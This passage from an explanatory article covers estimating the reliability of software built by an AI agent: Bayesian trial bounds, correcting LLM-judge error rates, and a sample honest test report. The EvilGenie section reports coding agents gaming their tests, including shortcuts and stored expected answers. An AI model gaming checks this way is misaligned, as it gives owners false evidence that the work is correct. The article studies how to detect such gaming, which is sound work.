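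Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply this to an assessor who states only the probability *p* that a program has no faults. They prove that the worst case is a program that, if faulty, fails at one particular rate *q*. After *n* clean trials,

P(next *m* uses go well) = [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't have to guess *q*, because the method uses whichever value gives the lowest chance of future success. Suppose that *p* is 50% and the program has passed 20 trials. If a faulty program failed half the time, it would almost never have passed them all, so this program is almost certainly correct and the next 20 uses are almost certainly safe. If a faulty program failed once in 1,000 uses, it would probably get through the next 20 as well. The worst rate lies in between, at about 4.3%, where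 a fault could easily escape the trials and then cause a failure soon afterward. Even at that rate, there is an 83% chance that the next 20 uses will all succeed.

The result depends only on the ratio of future uses to past ones. In Strigini and Povyakalo's example, a fleet of cars has used a safety system for a year without failure. A prior belief of 50% that the system has no faults guarantees a chance above 80% of no failure in the next year, and a belief of 90% guarantees more than 95%. With a 50% belief and ten times as many future uses as past ones, the guaranteed chance falls to about 60%.

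The worst case depends on the question. If the owner asks whether the program has any fault, the worst case is a fault that causes failures so rarely that the trials would hardly ever expose it. Clean trials then add almost nothing, and confidence stays near 50%. Strigini and Povyakalo also warn that a prior that sounds pessimistic can produce an optimistic answer. For example, if the owner assumes that any fault would cause frequent failures, a few clean trials are enough to rule out faults almost completely.

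### When a trial fails

If a trial fails, the agent will presumably repair the program. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recall an earlier result that it is more cautious to count the failure and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the trials from zero as if the repaired program were new.

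In one calculation, an assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that the next 46 uses will all go well. If one trial fails, the required total rises to 9,229. If the assessor instead restarted the count after a failure on trial 1,000, the total would be only 5,602.

The choice of prior matters even more. Salako and Muhammad repeated the calculation for an assessor who specifies only the probability that the failure rate lies in each of three ranges. In one version, this assessor needs 46,861 trials without a failure, about ten times the earlier number, or 52,320 trials if one fails. They also cite work showing that small departures from independence between trials can change such results significantly.

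An agent that sees a failed trial can also tailor its repair to the request used in that trial, so the owner needs new requests to test whether the repair works in general.

### When the judge makes mistakes

To save the accountant's time, the owner could have a language model judge the answers. The share of answers that it passes will usually differ from the share that are right. If *r* is the share of right answers, and *t* and *f* are again the shares of right and wrong ones that pass, the judge passes a share

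*s* = *r* *t* + (1 − *r*) *f*

Solving for *r* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its authors published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

*r* = (*s* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. One of their examples is a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

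| Answers that are right | Answers the judge passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% |

This judge's pass rate is too high for a poor program and too low for a good one. If it passes 87% of answers, the corrected rate is (0.87 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 95%.

The error rates *t* and *f* come from answers that people have also graded, so they are uncertain too. If people graded 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones to measure these rates, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from about 87% to 100% around that estimate of 95%, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of other answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction. It also compares newer methods that, in simulations, make better use of the human grades.

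*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. The denominator *t* − *f* measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other figures. On a set of biology questions, one judge's *t* − *f* was only 0.09 for answers by the model Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Error rates measured on one model's work can therefore be badly wrong for another's. On the biology questions, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models favored the less accurate one with high confidence.

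A milder version of the problem appears in the study of judges for web agents, in which Rosset and colleagues rescored runs from the WebVoyager benchmark with their stricter Universal Verifier. The benchmark's own judge had passed 74.6% of the runs by an agent called Fara-7B, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. If the Universal Verifier's verdicts are correct, the benchmark's judge had passed 99% of the right runs and 60% of the wrong ones.

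Suppose we used those two error rates to correct the same judge's score for a second agent, based on GPT-5. The judge passed 90.6% of that agent's runs, so the corrected figure would be (0.906 − 0.60) / (0.99 − 0.60) = 78%. The Universal Verifier passed 71% of the same runs. The correction removed most of the error but not all, because the judge passed 72% of the second agent's wrong runs instead of 60%. Fiedler recommends reporting *t* − *f* for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected score.

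A judge's misses also raise the upper bound given by the rule of three. If the judge overlooks 20% of wrong answers and passes all 60 trials, the bound on the true failure rate is 5% / 0.8, or about 6%, instead of 5%.

### Held-out tests that resemble the visible ones

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested whether held-out tests reveal an agent that games its checks. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming contest problems, with the test files in a folder the agents could read and edit. For each problem, they withheld 30% of the tests, up to ten. They also had language models check the final code for gaming, and a person reviewed the solutions any method flagged.

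The language models were very effective at detecting gaming on problems with clear requirements, and held-out tests added little. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on these problems and missed no confirmed case. Held-out tests exposed solutions that stored the expected answers. But in three cases, Claude Code with the older model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a shortcut that passed every visible and held-out test without solving the general problem. Failing a held-out test didn't prove gaming either, since four of the 14 solutions that passed only the visible tests were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

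The held-out tests were a random sample of the same test set, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* instead combined features, and exposed many faults. The owner should therefore take trials from real work instead of setting aside some of the agent's own tests.

The language models' success may not carry over to the company's program. Contest solutions are short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger programs. People also reviewed only some of the unflagged solutions, so the count may omit cases that the judges missed. Detecting gaming is also a narrower task than detecting errors, since a program written without gaming can still be wrong.

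### A figure for the company's program

The owner can now estimate the probability that the program correctly answers every query its specification allows. All the inputs are invented, and each one assumes that the conditions before it hold:

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the task correctly | 0.909 | 90.9% |
| All 40 steps are right, given a correct reading | 0.652 | 59.3% |
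| Nothing important is unexamined or badly combined, given that all steps are right | 0.85 | 50.4% |

The first figure is the confidence after ten checks that could share one misreading. The second applies the product rule to 40 steps, each with 98.9% confidence. The first condition rules out a shared misreading, which makes it more reasonable to treat the steps as independent. The 0.85 is a guess, and the owner could replace it with an estimate from a sample of the agent's finished programs in which every step was correct.

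So after 40 passed tests, the program is about as likely to be wrong as right.

The owner then runs 20 end-to-end trials with expected answers from the accountant, and all of them succeed. Suppose that if the program has a flaw, each trial has a 10% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A flawed program then passes all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%. Bayes' rule gives

0.504 / (0.504 + 0.496 × 0.122) = 89%

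Twenty trials of the finished result have raised confidence more than the owner might expect, because each one could expose a flaw from any source. If a language model that missed 20% of wrong answers had judged the trials, each would have had only an 8% chance of exposing a flaw, and confidence would be 84%.

Some flaws may be invisible to every trial of this kind. If 30% of flawed programs have only such flaws, for example a security hole that never changes an answer on the accountant's list, a flawed program passes all 20 trials with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.122, or 38.5%. (For this calculation, the owner's claim has to include security.) Confidence is then

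0.504 / (0.504 + 0.496 × 0.385) = 72.5%

or about 73%. More trials would help only a little. With 60, confidence would be 77%, and an unlimited number could hardly raise it further.

### Which input matters most

Starting from the 73%, this table changes one input at a time, first to a worse value and then to a better one:

| Input | Value used | Worse value | Confidence | Better value | Confidence |
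|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task read correctly | 91% | 80% | 67% | 98% | 76% |
| Wrong steps that each test catches | 80% | 60% | 56% | 95% | 85% |
| Nothing unexamined or badly combined | 85% | 60% | 59% | 95% | 77% |
| Chance that a trial exposes a visible flaw | 10% | 5% | 65% | 20% | 77% |
| Flaws invisible to every trial | 30% | 50% | 64% | 10% | 83% |

The detection rate of the step tests has the largest effect, 29 percentage points, because it applies to all 40 steps. The owner can measure it with planted errors, so it is a good place to start. The ranking of the inputs depends partly on the range chosen for each, and someone who knew more about one input could reasonably use a narrower range for it.

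A few hard steps would matter more than anything in the table. If four of the 40 steps were hard, and each had a 55% chance of being right after passing its check, confidence in the whole program would be 5% before the trials and only 12% after 20 clean ones. The 12% is somewhat too low, because trials are more likely to catch a program with several wrong steps than one with a single flaw.

Setting every input in the table to its worse value gives an overall figure of 28%, and setting them all to their better values gives 98%. The inputs are unlikely to be all bad or all good at once, but an owner who has measured none of them can't rule out much of that range. The supplier could narrow the range by thoroughly examining a few other programs that the agent built the same way. If only half of the agent's programs were right, five examined programs would all be right about 3% of the time.

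### What an honest report contains

A report that lists 40 passes leaves out most of the inputs to this calculation. For the company's program, a more useful one might contain these invented entries:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| The claim | Version 1.0 correctly answers every query that the specification allows and shows customer data only to authorized staff |
| Step tests | All 40 passed. The JOIN test caught 40 of 50 planted errors, and nobody has measured the other 39 tests |
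| Failed attempts | 36 steps passed at once. Steps 12, 17, 26 and 31 needed between two and six attempts |
| Source of expected answers | The agent wrote all 40 step tests from its own reading of the specification |
| Not examined | Security, two people saving at the same moment, and speed with more than 10,000 orders |
| End-to-end trials | The program gave the accountant's answer to all 20 queries, drawn at random from last year's log. The agent never saw them |
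| Confidence | About 73% if no step was hard, and between 28% and 98% for the range of inputs considered. Much lower if the four steps that needed several attempts were hard |

The claim has to specify which version was tested, because a later repair can introduce new faults. The report should give the number of planted errors as well as the detection rate, since catching 40 of 50 errors is much stronger evidence than catching four of five. If a language model judged the trials, the report should also include its error rates and whose work the researchers used to measure them.

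The entry on failed attempts should change how the owner reads the last entry. Four steps needed repeated attempts, and they look very much like the four hard steps in the calculation, so the 73% no longer applies. Before relying on the program, the owner should have someone examine those four steps and then recalculate the figure.
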